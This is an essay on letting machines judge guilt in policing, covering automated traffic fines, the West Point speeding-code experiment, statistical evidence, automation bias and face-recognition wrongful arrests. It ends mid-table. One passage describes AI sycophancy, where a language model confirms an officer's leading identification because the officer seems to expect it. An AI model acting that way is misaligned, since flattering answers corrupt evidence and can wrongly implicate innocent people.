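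### The same rule for everyone

In *Discretionless Policing*, Joh (2007) asked what would happen if a computer took over traffic stops. American regulators had just approved a short-range radio standard that would let cars exchange data with devices in the road. A car could transmit its speed, its location and any problem with its registration, and a computer could issue the ticket. The United Arab Emirates had announced a plan to put similar devices in cars. Joh stressed that the police would have to give up most traffic enforcement, or drivers would face both the machine and the officer. American carmakers never fitted the radios widely, and the police still make traffic stops.

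Her target was police discretion, which is unavoidable because no department has the staff to enforce every law each time somebody breaks it. But officers exercise it out of sight, and few people can find out why an officer stopped one car and not another. Officers can also choose drastic responses to minor offenses. In *Atwater v. City of Lago Vista* (2001), the Supreme Court upheld an officer's decision to handcuff and jail a mother for seat belt violations, though the maximum penalty was a fine.

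Joh describes how this freedom can lead to racial bias. Officers expect danger, so they develop a mental shorthand for the kind of person who might attack them, which can turn into an assumption about race. Almost everyone breaks some traffic law, so an officer who suspects a driver of carrying drugs can wait for a late signal and use it as an excuse to pull him over. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that such a pretext doesn't make the stop unlawful if there really was a violation. Joh cites research suggesting that minority drivers break traffic laws at about the same rate as white drivers, although police stop them more often.

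Officers also misreport facts in some drivers' favour. Nearly a third of speeding tickets in Florida are for exactly nine miles an hour over the limit, because officers often write down a lower speed than they measured to spare the driver a bigger fine. Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, found that the state's highway patrol gave this discount less often to minority drivers than to white ones, and estimated that 42% of officers discriminated. A system that copies the measured speed on to the ticket gives officers no opportunity to choose who gets the discount.

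This is strong evidence for consistency in speeding cases, but it doesn't carry over easily to a robot that watches people. A tunnel camera needs only a number plate and two timestamps. Software that looks for theft has to process a person's body, clothes and movements, so it can make more mistakes about some groups than others even when it applies the same threshold to everybody.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

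Someone has to write even an offence as simple as speeding into code. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Shay, Hartzog and colleagues (2013) tested how much that person decides. They recruited 52 programmers, who were computer science students at the US military academy at West Point, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). All of the programmers received the same data on the speed of a Toyota Prius during an hour-long commute and the speed limits along the route. Each had two weeks to write a program that would issue mock tickets, without working with the others.

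One group had instructions to apply the letter of the law, and another to apply its intent. A third followed a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

The Uehiro Centre reports that the programs ranged from issuing no tickets to issuing one for every sensor reading above the limit. The strictest interpretation produced more than 500 tickets for a single trip, on a route where the driver would normally pass two police cars at most. Results varied less among the programmers who had the specification.

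Suppose the car spends a minute at three miles an hour over the limit while the sensor takes a reading every second. A literal program counts 60 offences, another treats the minute as one continuous offence, and a third ignores it because officers usually allow drivers at least five miles an hour over the limit. All three use the correct speed and limit. The statute doesn't settle which program is right, because nobody drafting it imagined a sensor that checked the car every second. Hills also pushed the car over the limit even when the cruise control was set exactly to it, so a program with no tolerance would punish a driver who was trying to obey.

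So automation had moved the discretion from the officer to the programmer. A programmer decides in advance for every driver, and drivers who could have argued with an officer may never learn that there was a choice. Enforcement is consistent only within one program, so the same commuter could get no tickets in one town and several hundred in a neighbouring town that bought different software. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), all but one of the programmers said they wouldn't want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, and the other said she would agree if she could build in an exemption for herself.

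The programmers had no legal training, and the fines weren't real. A police force would presumably notice that a program had issued 500 tickets for one journey before sending them out. The experiment is therefore better evidence against leaving these choices to a contractor than against automating the enforcement of speed limits. The paper recommends creating a body to set standards for such systems and letting outsiders examine their code.

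Writing law as code can improve the law. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* (2026), a study of Italy's election rules, describes an early project that turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program and, in doing so, exposed hidden imprecisions in the act. Similarly, a legislature that wanted automatic speeding fines would have to specify how many offences a minute of speeding counts as, which it could previously leave to the officer's common sense.

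### What leniency is for

Joh noticed that automated enforcement would prevent stops made on a pretext, but would also leave the driver without a sympathetic officer to talk to. Someone rushing a badly injured passenger to hospital may have a defence of necessity, and an officer who looks into the back seat might offer an escort. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, point out that a program's designers have to foresee such cases and won't foresee them all. The paper's example is a robotic car that slides through a stop sign on snow and records that it stopped, because its wheels weren't turning.

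They also object more broadly that lawmakers wrote many rules assuming that enforcing them would take time and money. A law with harsh fines and few inspectors is mild in practice. *Automated Regulatory Enforcement* calls this "optimal hypocrisy", in which activists get their strict rule and most voters hardly notice it. Its example is a Maryland highway with a 55-mile-an-hour limit, where a driver who kept to 55 would risk being hit from behind.

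*Man vs. Machine* (Browne, Gazze and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment in Fresno, California, where machines were used to enforce such a rule literally. The city allowed people to water their gardens on only three nights a week in summer. Its five part-time inspectors issued 3,113 fines in 2016, but smart meters could detect every violation. In the experiment, some households stayed under human inspection, while the city used the meters to judge others automatically. Automation raised the share of households punished from 0.1% to 14%. Violations fell by 17% and water use by 3%, but complaints rose by 1,102%, and the city cancelled the scheme.

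As far as anyone knows, the meters were mostly right. People had lived comfortably with the rule for two decades, but objected once it applied to them every week. Defenders of automation can fairly answer that the rule was the problem, and that a law nobody will tolerate when it is fully enforced should be rewritten. The ACLU expects full enforcement of speed limits to slow some drivers down, push some limits up and cause a good deal of resentment.

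Hartzog and colleagues would rather preserve some inefficiency in law enforcement. They divide it into surveillance, analysis and action, and argue that whoever automates one stage should keep people involved in another. For example, officers should review what automated cameras flag, and a human should hear appeals against automatic fines.

Their remedy for unforeseen cases is sound, but keeping enforcement inefficient is a poor way to be lenient. If a town forgives speeding only because it has too few officers, the drivers who escape are lucky or the kind of people officers like. The Czech town's 14-kilometre margin applies equally to everyone, and voters can debate whether it is too generous. A driver with an unforeseen reason for speeding, such as a passenger bleeding in the back seat, can then appeal to a person.

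### A judge with nothing to fear

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made a different argument for machines, one about war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he argued that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than human soldiers do. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it never has to shoot before it knows who is there. It doesn't panic or want revenge. People under stress also fit new information to what they already expect to see, a mistake Arkin thought robots could avoid.

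Arkin claimed just that a robot might do better than human troops, not that it would be perfect. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that non-combatants deserve dignity and respect.

The battlefield argument also applies to policing. Roger Fortson was holding a gun pointed at the floor when he opened his door to a deputy. Hamilton and Shackelford write that the deputy shot him before telling him to drop it. A machine could have waited to see what he did next, and if waiting had been a mistake, the county would have lost a machine rather than a deputy.

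But the benefit comes from taking the officer out of danger, and a robot with a human operator does that too. In Mountain View, California, residents reported a man waving a knife. Police sent drones, and the people watching the live video saw that he had no visible weapon and decided how to respond. Officers settled the matter without force. City police don't often face the problems Arkin could raise in reply, that an enemy may jam a soldier's radio link or that a remote operator may be too slow. If the link to a patrol robot fails, the robot can usually stand still, since the argument is that a robot can take the risk of waiting. The exception is an attack on somebody else, where someone could die if the robot waits, but the robot can respond to that threat without finding anyone guilty.

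### Decisions that leave a record

An officer who stops someone may write two lines about it, or none. A robot can store the footage, score, threshold and software version behind each decision. Defence lawyers could then look for patterns over thousands of cases. They could also rerun a case with one detail changed, which is impossible with an officer. If the software flags a man in a hooded top but not the same man making the same movements in a suit jacket, the lawyers could show a judge that bias.

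Hartzog and colleagues describe automated systems as completely predictable, with the same input always producing the same output. This is true of a tunnel camera but less true of a vision-language model, which can give a different answer when somebody rewords the question. The model's stored calculations also don't give a reason that a judge could read, so a log would record exactly what the model did, but people would still have to guess why.

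A record also helps only if someone competent examines it in time. *One Vote, Several Parliaments* describes a case in New South Wales, where software counts votes in some elections. The law was ambiguous about which transfer of votes counted as the last one when several candidates won seats at the same stage. The official specification contradicted itself, and the certified software followed the defective reading, which changed the result of a council election. Researchers could work out what had gone wrong because they had documents to compare, but certification had already failed to catch the mistake. Someone accused of theft would need such a mistake to be found before the hearing.

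### Compared with which officer?

Supporters of machine judgement want to compare it with the officers a city actually has, rather than with the wise and patient constable critics sometimes use as the standard. The best evidence on real officers comes from New York.

Between January 2004 and June 2012, New York City's police made about 4.4 million street stops on reasonable suspicion. According to the court's findings in *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), 88% of them ended without an arrest or a summons. Officers frisked about half the people they stopped and found a weapon in 1.5% of those frisks. On this evidence, the imaginary theft detector, which was right 1.9% of the time, would have been about as reliable as a New York frisk. The judge ruled that the police had been violating people's constitutional rights.

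In *Precinct or Prejudice?*, Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) examined stops in which the officer suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. They built a statistical model to estimate the chance of finding one from what the officer knew before the stop. In more than 40% of the stops, the chance was below 1%, and Black and Hispanic people were over-represented in those stops. If the police had made only the 6% of stops that the model rated most promising, they would still have found most of the weapons.

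That is about the strongest result on the supporters' side, but the model relied on a good deal of human help. It used forms on which officers had recorded where they were and what had made them suspicious, such as a bulge in a jacket, so it only sorted suspicions that officers already had. It was also trained only on people whom officers had chosen to stop. A robot scanning everyone on the pavement would have none of this help. A search can also settle whether a man has a gun in his pocket, but nothing in the woman's pocket can prove that she meant to steal the honey.

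Officers could still use such a model without using it to accuse anybody. It could show an officer that a planned stop had less than a 1% chance of finding a weapon, and a department could forbid stops below a set probability. The software would then decide the outcome only when it prevented a stop. If it was wrong, the police might miss a weapon, but nobody would be searched solely because of the software.

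## What are the arguments against letting machines judge guilt?

Objections start when a machine's finding counts against a person. Few people would object to software that stops an officer from searching someone on a 1% chance. Critics say that machines can't understand what goes on between people in the street, and that a probability isn't proof. They say that anyone accused deserves a judge who can be held responsible for the decision. They also warn that accurate machines would give more power to police forces that treat people unjustly. Better technology would answer some of these objections, and imagining a machine that never gets a case wrong helps show which would remain.

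### Understanding what people are doing

Amanda Sharkey (2020), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, argues for keeping robots out of situations that demand moral competence. (She is at the University of Sheffield, like Noel Sharkey, who forecast the robot arrests.) Applied to a patrol robot, her argument runs:

1. Judging whether someone in the street has done wrong takes moral competence, including an understanding of the social situation.
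2. Robots don't have this competence and are unlikely to acquire it soon.
3. People shouldn't give a machine a role that requires abilities it lacks.
4. So people shouldn't let robots judge wrongdoing in the street.

Sharkey thinks a decision needs moral competence when the situation is ambiguous and has no single correct answer. A cash machine that pays out the right amount doesn't need it, but a robot bartender would, because it would have to decide whom to stop serving. Her argument barely applies to Hangzhou's robots, since reminding a rider about a helmet is closer to what the cash machine does. It applies more to accusing the woman with the honey, which is closer to the bartender's decision.

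Sharkey first published the paper in 2017, and most of her evidence for the second premise is about what robots could do then. Her examples include three systems that could each handle only one kind of situation. In one experiment, a robot crossed an arena with a hole in it while another robot, standing in for a human, headed for the hole. The first robot simulated the results of its possible moves and blocked the other's path. When two stand-ins headed for the hole at once, it sometimes hesitated because it wasn't programmed to choose which to save first. Another system learned from past cases when a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. The third, a software agent in a simulated world, learned from stories to get medicine without stealing it.

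That evidence is now out of date. A single language model can discuss the patient, the medicine and the honey in one conversation, and its answer about the woman usually changes if someone mentions that she had paid. Sharkey also cited a 2009 observation that nobody had built a machine with a robust understanding of ordinary language, but that claim is hard to defend today.

But a patrol robot has to work out the situation from its own sensors, and Sharkey considers this much harder than advising on facts a person has typed in. The video tests described earlier support her view, but most of the models in them were small or have since been replaced. A police force that wanted to rely on a newer model would have to test it on real encounters.

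Sharkey also gives a reason for doubt that would apply to any machine without a living body. She cites the philosopher Patricia Churchland, who traces morality to the way mammals care for themselves and their young. A robot feels no pain and cares about nothing, so it has no concern to extend to others. Sharkey concedes that her prediction about the near future "cannot be proved". A judge also may not have to care in this way. Another philosopher she discusses, Jesse Prinz, argues that empathy is biased and unnecessary for moral judgement, although he thinks other emotions are essential. Even if he is right about emotions, a machine incapable of moral judgement might still reach the same findings as a good judge.

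In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) doubts that a machine could judge guilt reliably. He argues that robots detect physical features and can't recognise moral properties such as innocence, so their programmers have to find physical features that usually go with the moral ones. In war, the rule against killing the innocent might become a rule against firing at two-legged figures without a rifle or a certain uniform. Spies and terrorists can defeat such a rule by changing their clothes, and there are too few of them for software to learn a dependable pattern. Moral principles also depend on one another, so a programmer can't write a separate rule for each. For example, whether soldiers may put civilians at risk depends partly on whether the attack is necessary.

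A robot at a market might assume that anyone who pockets goods and walks past the cash box is stealing. A thief who knew this could avoid detection by stopping at the cash box to buy an apple. An honest customer who paid for a jar before pocketing it would set off the alarm.

However, an officer can't see ownership or innocence either, and has to ask questions. Miller's uniform rule is also fixed and hand-written, whereas a newer system could ask the stallholder and take the answer into account. Miller limits his analysis to existing robots but calls them "constitutively unable" to perform morally significant joint actions. A survey of existing machines can't show that later ones must also be unable to perform them.

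The best reply to Sharkey is therefore to build such systems and test them. She is unconvinced, because developers want to show off a system's strengths and have little interest in finding its limits. She adds that nobody needs to leave children with an unfeeling robot nanny to learn that it would harm them. Using independent testers would answer her first objection, and running trials in which officers make all the decisions would largely answer the second. Her argument is a good reason not to let robots judge people yet, but it would not apply to a machine that never made a mistake.

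### Why a 99% chance may not be proof

A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard. Footage from a distant camera, too blurred to identify anyone, shows 99 of them attacking a guard while one stands apart. A prosecutor picks one prisoner at random and charges him. With no other evidence, the chance that he took part is 99%.

Convicting him seems wrong to most people, although 99% is well above the 91% that Blackstone's ratio implies. If a 99% probability of guilt were enough, the prosecutor could convict all 100 men one after another, knowing that one of them was innocent. (The legal scholar Charles Nesson published the original version in 1979, with 25 prisoners.) Suppose instead that an officer in a watchtower recognises one of the attackers, and that such identifications are right 95% of the time. Many people would convict on that evidence, even though the probability of guilt is lower.

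The psychologist Gary Wells found a similar pattern in 1992, using a civil case about a bus that had run over a dog. People thought a bus company was about equally likely to be to blame whether the evidence was its share of the local buses or the word of a witness of known reliability. But they were much more willing to hold the company liable when the evidence came from the witness.

The objection to machine judges is short:

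1. Statistical evidence alone can't justify a conviction, however high the probability.
2. A machine's finding is only statistical evidence.
3. So a machine's finding alone can't justify a conviction.

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the evidence against the prisoner. David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher (2012) argue that it lacks what they call sensitivity. Evidence of guilt is sensitive if it would probably have been different had the accused been innocent. The camera would still have shown 99 attackers if this prisoner had been the one standing apart, so the 99% figure isn't sensitive. The officer in the watchtower probably wouldn't have named him if he had stayed out of the attack. Enoch and colleagues think sensitivity matters because of incentives. A prisoner who knows that the court will convict him on the 99% figure whatever he does has no legal reason to stay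 out of the attack.

Martin Smith, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, asks instead what would need explaining if the evidence were misleading. If the officer names an innocent man, something must have gone wrong. Perhaps the officer had the sun in his eyes or was lying. If the randomly chosen prisoner turns out to be innocent, there is nothing to explain, because one of the hundred had to be. Smith thinks a conviction needs evidence that could mislead only if something abnormal had happened.

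Both accounts rule out a score that only measures how closely the woman resembles past shoplifters. She would have had the same coat and walk even if she had stolen nothing, and an honest person who looks like a thief would need no special explanation.

A detector that responds to what she does is harder to classify. If she had left the jar on the table, the software probably wouldn't have reported that she pocketed it, so the report passes the sensitivity test. The result of Smith's test depends on whether anyone can explain the mistakes. If an engineer can trace a false report to a reflection in the jar, the case resembles that of the officer with the sun in his eyes. If the maker can only say that 5% of innocent people get flagged and she was one of them, it is more like the prison yard case.

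The same detector could pass the sensitivity test for one claim and fail it for another. Suppose it labels the act "theft". If she had paid ten minutes earlier, her movements would have been the same, and the detector would still have labelled them "theft". A low average error rate can hide this failure, so a court should ask how the software would label an innocent version of the act at issue.

A machine's finding differs from a witness's testimony. Witnesses also make mistakes at some rate, and courts don't dismiss what they say as statistics, but witnesses claim to know something. A lawyer can ask how they know it, and they can go to prison for lying. American courts have generally not treated automatic output as testimony. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the two sides disputed which side of the Mexican border a man had been on when agents arrested him. The prosecution showed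 a satellite picture on which Google Earth had automatically marked the coordinates. A federal appeals court held that the marker wasn't hearsay, because no person had made the statement. The defence could still dispute the program's accuracy, but it couldn't cross-examine the program.

A language model can reply to questions, but the person asking may influence its replies. *Will AI Sycophancy Contaminate Law Enforcement?* (Laperruque, 2026) raises the problem that AI systems tend to flatter users and validate their views. Suppose an officer asks, "Is this the woman who stole the honey?" and the model agrees because the officer seems to expect it. The model would also have agreed if she were innocent, so its answer fails the sensitivity test. A witness who is eager to please has the same fault, but the machine has an advantage because a defence lawyer can ask it again in neutral words and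 see whether the answer changes.

The second premise is therefore false of some machines, and the first is open to dispute. Courts do convict on evidence whose strength is expressed as a number. England's Court of Appeal accepted this in *R v Tsekiri* (2017), where the case against a robber rested on DNA from a car's door handle. Unlike the evidence in the prison yard, the DNA was sensitive: if he had never touched the handle, his DNA very probably wouldn't have been on it. Someone who cares only about avoiding mistakes could go further and convict on the 99% probability alone. Convicting a hundred prisoners that way would punish one innocent man, while convicting a hundred people on identifications that are 95% reliable would punish five.

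Engineers could meet most of this objection by building systems that respond to a person's conduct and ignore the type of person they seem to be. A machine that never made a mistake would pass the sensitivity test, because it would have cleared the woman if she had been innocent. The objection is also weaker against a stop than against a conviction. In *Kansas v. Glover*, the Supreme Court allowed a stop that rested largely on the assumption that a car's driver is usually its owner.

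### A judge who can answer

Suppose the machine is right about the woman, and she did steal the honey. She may still object that nobody listened to her. The argument behind her complaint is:

1. The state owes an accused person a judge who can consider her reply, give reasons and answer for the decision.
2. A machine can't do these things.
3. So the state may not let a machine judge her.

Research on procedural justice, meaning how fairly people think an authority treats them, gives some support to the first premise. The psychologist Tom Tyler surveyed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and the courts. He reported in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that they cared a good deal about fair treatment, not only about whether they won. Later work usually divides fair treatment into four parts: a chance to speak, neutral decisions, respect, and signs that the authority means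 well. People who think the police treat them fairly are more likely to say they obey the law. Much of this evidence comes from surveys, so it's hard to tell how much fair treatment causes obedience.

A machine might be neutral but give people too little chance to speak. Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested this in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), with experiments in which people rated human judges as fairer than AI judges. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave a decision people could understand. The preference for humans also seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from a feeling that a machine couldn't understand the person being judged. If so, some of the gap may close as people see machines get more cases right.

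The participants were imagining these cases, and people who are actually accused may feel differently. Accused people also have less choice than victims. *‘To whom am I speaking?’* (Bradford, Kyprianides and colleagues, 2025), which is about reporting crimes by live chat to human and AI operators, describes how British police promote "channel choice". A victim who dislikes a chatbot may be able to telephone instead, but a suspect stopped by a robot can't ask for a different channel.

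In any case, ratings of fairness can't settle what the state owes people. A machine could ask the woman for her side of the story, thank her warmly and ignore every word, and she might go away satisfied. The appeal to dignity is meant to explain why this would still wrong her. Sharkey reports a version of the argument from Bonnie Docherty, an opponent of autonomous weapons, who argues that people can feel how serious it is to harm someone, whereas a robot couldn't understand the value of the life it took. Similarly, a machine calculates a prison sentence without knowing, as a human judge does, what a year in prison would be like.

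This argument is serious for prison sentences but weak for parking fines, where a driver may well prefer a quick machine to a judge who understands suffering. Human courts don't always provide that understanding either. Many defendants who plead guilty get only a few minutes with a judge.

Miller accepts that machines could fill simple roles in an organisation, such as lifting a piano on to a truck together, but he objects to giving them a police officer's role because moral rights and duties partly define it. The right to arrest someone comes partly from the community's need for security, and principles such as not killing the innocent limit it. Miller argues that a robot can't have such duties because it doesn't recognise moral reasons or act on them, and that it can't justify its conduct to an authority, so its designers, operators and owners have to. He also argues that officials have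 to keep working out what their institution's goal requires as circumstances change, whereas a robot pursues goals that people have given it. At a noisy but peaceful protest, for example, police have to decide whether protecting the public means clearing the square or guarding the marchers.

The best reply is that the institution can answer for the machine. A speed camera can't justify a fine, but the authority that sends the fine can produce the photograph and the calibration record, and an official can hear the appeal. Courts can hold a city liable although a city has no feelings. Miller could reply that this only works because there are people inside the city government who can recognise a moral reason. That seems right, but it means the answerable person could come in after the machine's finding, as long as she has the power and the time to overturn it. (Whether anyone can fairly take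 the blame for a choice she didn't make is a further problem.)

Technology could also weaken the second premise. A language model can already take a reply into account and give reasons in plain English. But those reasons may not describe how the model reached its finding, and a judge would need a way to check. Sharkey cites a proposal that a machine makes an ethical decision only if it can doubt itself, reconsider the decision and adjust how it decides later. Current models can reconsider when someone challenges them, but most don't apply what they learned to the next case unless a developer retrains them or gives them a record to consult.

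One argument against letting machines judge guilt applies even to a machine that never makes a mistake. Suppose such a machine correctly finds that a man stole a bicycle, and a court convicts him without a hearing. If a trial is only a way of finding out the truth, he has lost almost nothing. The philosopher Antony Duff thinks a trial also calls a citizen to answer to other citizens for a wrong. On that view, the man should hear the accusation from people who live under the same law, and they should hear his answer, even if everyone already knows what he did. Duff's view applies most naturally to crimes that carry real blame, which may be why so few people feel wronged when a machine issues a parking fine.

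### Accurate machines in unjust institutions

Accuracy in a judge is good only if the law and the punishment are tolerable. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required American officials to return people who had escaped from slavery, and officials sometimes seized the wrong person. A machine that identified every fugitive correctly would have prevented those mistakes, but it would have made the law far worse.

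Williams and Haring, in *No Justice, No Robots*, make an argument of this type about American police today. They are roboticists writing for other roboticists, and they conclude that their colleagues should refuse to work with the police at all:

1. A roboticist should work with an institution only if she has good reason to trust its aims and habits.
2. American policing has oppressed racial minorities and the poor since it began, and still does.
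3. Working with the police gives them more power and respectability, even if the robot does exactly what its designer intended.
4. Reform is unlikely to change this.
5. So roboticists should refuse.

Williams and Haring explain the role of trust with a fictional roboticist, Rita, who has built a delivery robot that Anton, a hospital worker, wants to use. Somebody could use the robot to push patients down the stairs, but Rita can dismiss the risk because neither Anton nor hospitals in general want to do that. If Anton is instead a police lieutenant and the robot disposes of bombs, Rita has to ask whether he would strap explosives to it, whether his colleagues would, and whether other departments would once they had the design. Even if nobody misuses the robot, her university's name may make the police look more scientific and trustworthy than they are. Williams and Haring add that partnerships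 with the police may make students from the communities that the police treat worst less likely to go into robotics.

To support the second premise, they trace the early police in the South to slave patrols, those in the Southwest to the Texas Rangers, and those in the Northeast to the control of immigrant workers. An institution can outgrow its origins, so their claim about the present matters more, and for that they rely mainly on the war on drugs. Federal grants rewarded police departments for drug arrests, and Black and brown people made up most of those arrested. Those convicted could then lose their jobs, public housing and the right to vote. Even a robot that correctly found drugs in a man's pocket would expose him to these consequences.

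They also give reasons to doubt reform. When New York reduced marijuana possession to a minor violation, they write, police responded by making more stops and issuing summonses that forced poor people to either miss work or face a charge for not appearing. (New York has since legalised the drug.) In Los Angeles, the advocacy group Campaign Zero found that the police upheld 5% of civilians' complaints overall, 1% of those about force and none of those about discrimination. The figures don't show how many complaints were justified, but it is hard to believe that none of those about discrimination were.

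Machines could make this worse by removing people who might refuse. Sharkey describes a similar criticism of the "ethical governor", software that Arkin designed to block a military robot's unlawful attacks. Unlike a soldier, the robot can't question an immoral order or refuse it. A police officer can decline to clear a homeless camp, or do it slowly and badly, but a city with obedient machines would no longer need the officer's agreement.

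The usual reply is to regulate the robots. Isaacs and colleagues agree that biased algorithms and uneven deployment could increase racial inequality, but they propose addressing this with the rules described earlier, including approval by elected lawmakers. *Policing Police Robots* points out that constitutional law and democratic norms constrain the police. *Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* proposes model protocols based on responsible use, accountability and openness.

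Refusing to use such machines also has drawbacks. If the police are as violent as Williams and Haring believe, machines that reduce encounters with officers, such as Chicago's traffic cameras, could protect the people they worry about most. Williams and Haring accept that some police robots would be useful, such as those that interview child witnesses or dispose of bombs. They want roboticists to develop these with groups other than the police, such as social workers, which would mean drastically cutting or abolishing existing police forces. That may work for interviews with children, but people who find bombs before those changes are made would still need help.

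Their argument is also specific to the United States. A reader in Denmark or Japan would have to examine the police there, and might reach a different conclusion. Even an American can accept the worry about power without accepting a complete boycott. Software that blocks weak searches reduces officers' power, while a robot that makes stops increases it. Williams and Haring would oppose both, because any partnership lends the police respectability, but the case against the robot is much stronger.

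Supporters of regulation rely on legislators, prosecutors and police chiefs to enforce the rules, and Williams and Haring doubt that these officials will. A city could answer that doubt by showing that it already disciplines officers who break existing rules, but not by making the robot more accurate.

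## If the robot only assists, does a person really decide?

Many objections to machine judges are weaker if the machine only reports and a person decides, because the accused then has someone to reason with and hold responsible. Police forces often describe their systems this way, and in Hangzhou an officer reviews the robots' files before fining anyone. But a reviewer who agrees with every finding gives the accused no protection. How well review protects the accused depends on how often reviewers reject wrong findings, and few police forces publish that figure.

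### Why people accept a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick showed two forms of it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), which used a simulated flight task. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only their instruments. People with the aid missed problems it didn't flag, and followed its advice even when reliable instruments contradicted it. Someone reviewing a patrol robot's alerts could miss a theft the robot didn't flag, or confirm one that never happened.

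Experiments with serving police officers are scarce. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested a task fairly similar to a patrol robot's job. Participants playing drone operators decided whether briefly shown images were of enemies or civilians. A robot then gave a random opinion, and participants could change their answer. When the robot disagreed, they usually did, and their accuracy fell substantially. However, they lacked the other evidence that a police reviewer can often consult.

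Peter Fussey and Daragh Murray (2019) studied six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live facial recognition on London streets. The software produced 42 matches that the researchers could assess. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. Of the 22 they stopped, 14 were the wrong person. If all 16 rejected matches were also wrong, the officers caught about half of the software's known mistakes. The software has improved since then, but those officers knew they were part of a trial and researchers were watching.

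Comparing unfamiliar faces is also hard. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), students looked for a person among the candidates that passport software had picked out, and got more than half of the adult faces wrong. Passport officers who used the system daily did no better, but specialist examiners did better by 20 percentage points.

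A short course may not be enough to protect people from bad advice either. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI. Every doctor could consult a language model's advice on six cases, but for half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

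People are more willing to accept an AI's mistakes when rejecting them takes extra work. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions, found that participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they reported. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A police force could create the same problem if officers could confirm an alert with one click but had to explain in writing why they rejected one.

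People don't defer more to machines in every experiment. In experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that people didn't follow an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. That is only partly reassuring, because people may trust both too much.

Overruling a machine isn't always an improvement. In Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that judges overruled recommendations for lenient bail more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk scores. In 2025, Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues reported a randomised trial in Wisconsin in which showing a judge risk scores did not significantly improve the judge's bail decisions.

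Deference to software matters more when many people use the same system. In *Part Man, Part Machine, All Cop*, Adensamer and Klausner (2021) call one official's prejudice "retail bias" and a system's prejudice "wholesale bias". They give the example of a caseworker who dislikes people with symmetrical eyebrows and deals with about 3,000 people a year. If software with the same dislike serves ten caseworkers in each of thirty offices, it can affect 900,000 people a year. Human reviewers could reduce that number, but only if they notice the pattern and disagree with the software.

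### Arrests after a false match

American police have arrested innocent people after retrospective face-recognition searches, which start from a picture of an unknown suspect. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project counted at least 16 known wrongful arrests, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother* (September 2026). The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* put the number at 15 in June 2026.

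The true number is probably higher, because people may never learn that software picked them out. Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, says police sometimes deliberately avoid recording their use of AI. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes another case, that of a 38-year-old man called "Nick". Nobody knows how many arrests followed a match, so we also can't tell from the figures how often such searches go wrong.

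Robert Dillon's case shows how several people can handle a false match without anyone stopping it. In November 2023, a man reportedly tried to lure a young girl out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. The sheriff's office in Jacksonville ran an image from security footage through a face-recognition database. It returned Dillon, who lived 300 miles away in Fort Myers, as a 93% match, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool* (2026). When an officer phoned him, Dillon denied any involvement and said he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. A restaurant employee then picked his photograph out of a line-up, and police used the match and the identification to get a warrant. They arrested him at home in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

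ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that the officer left important facts out of the warrant application. The image was poor, and a search of number-plate records found no sign of Dillon's vehicles in the area. An employee had also called the suspect a "regular", which is unlikely to describe Dillon, who lives five hours away. If the allegation is true, the magistrate reviewed the application without seeing the best reasons to reject it.

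The 93% was a similarity score, not the chance that Dillon was the man. If the real suspect isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, however high its score. Adensamer and Klausner point out that as biometric databases grow, they become more likely to contain a close match for someone who isn't in them.

The line-up depended on the face-recognition search, although it looked like separate evidence. The software picks out people who resemble the suspect. Police then place one of those people's photographs among "fillers", who resemble that person but may look less like the suspect. Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) quotes the ACLU's argument that this predictably taints the witness's choice. The witness and the software could both mistake the same lookalike for the suspect. Yu and Wessler, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police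 reliance*, attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to line-ups of this kind.

A match can also seem more certain as people pass it on. An investigator told police in one Maryland county that face-recognition software had identified Kimberlee Williams as a suspect in a series of bank frauds, but told police in two other counties only that somebody had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first case. Detectives compared the photographs and thought the two women looked similar. Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, but she spent six months in jail.

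The table gives evidence that could have cleared some of the others, as their lawyers, complaints or reporters describe it.

| Person | Arrested | What police ignored or failed to check |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | New Jersey, 2019 | Pending DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else |
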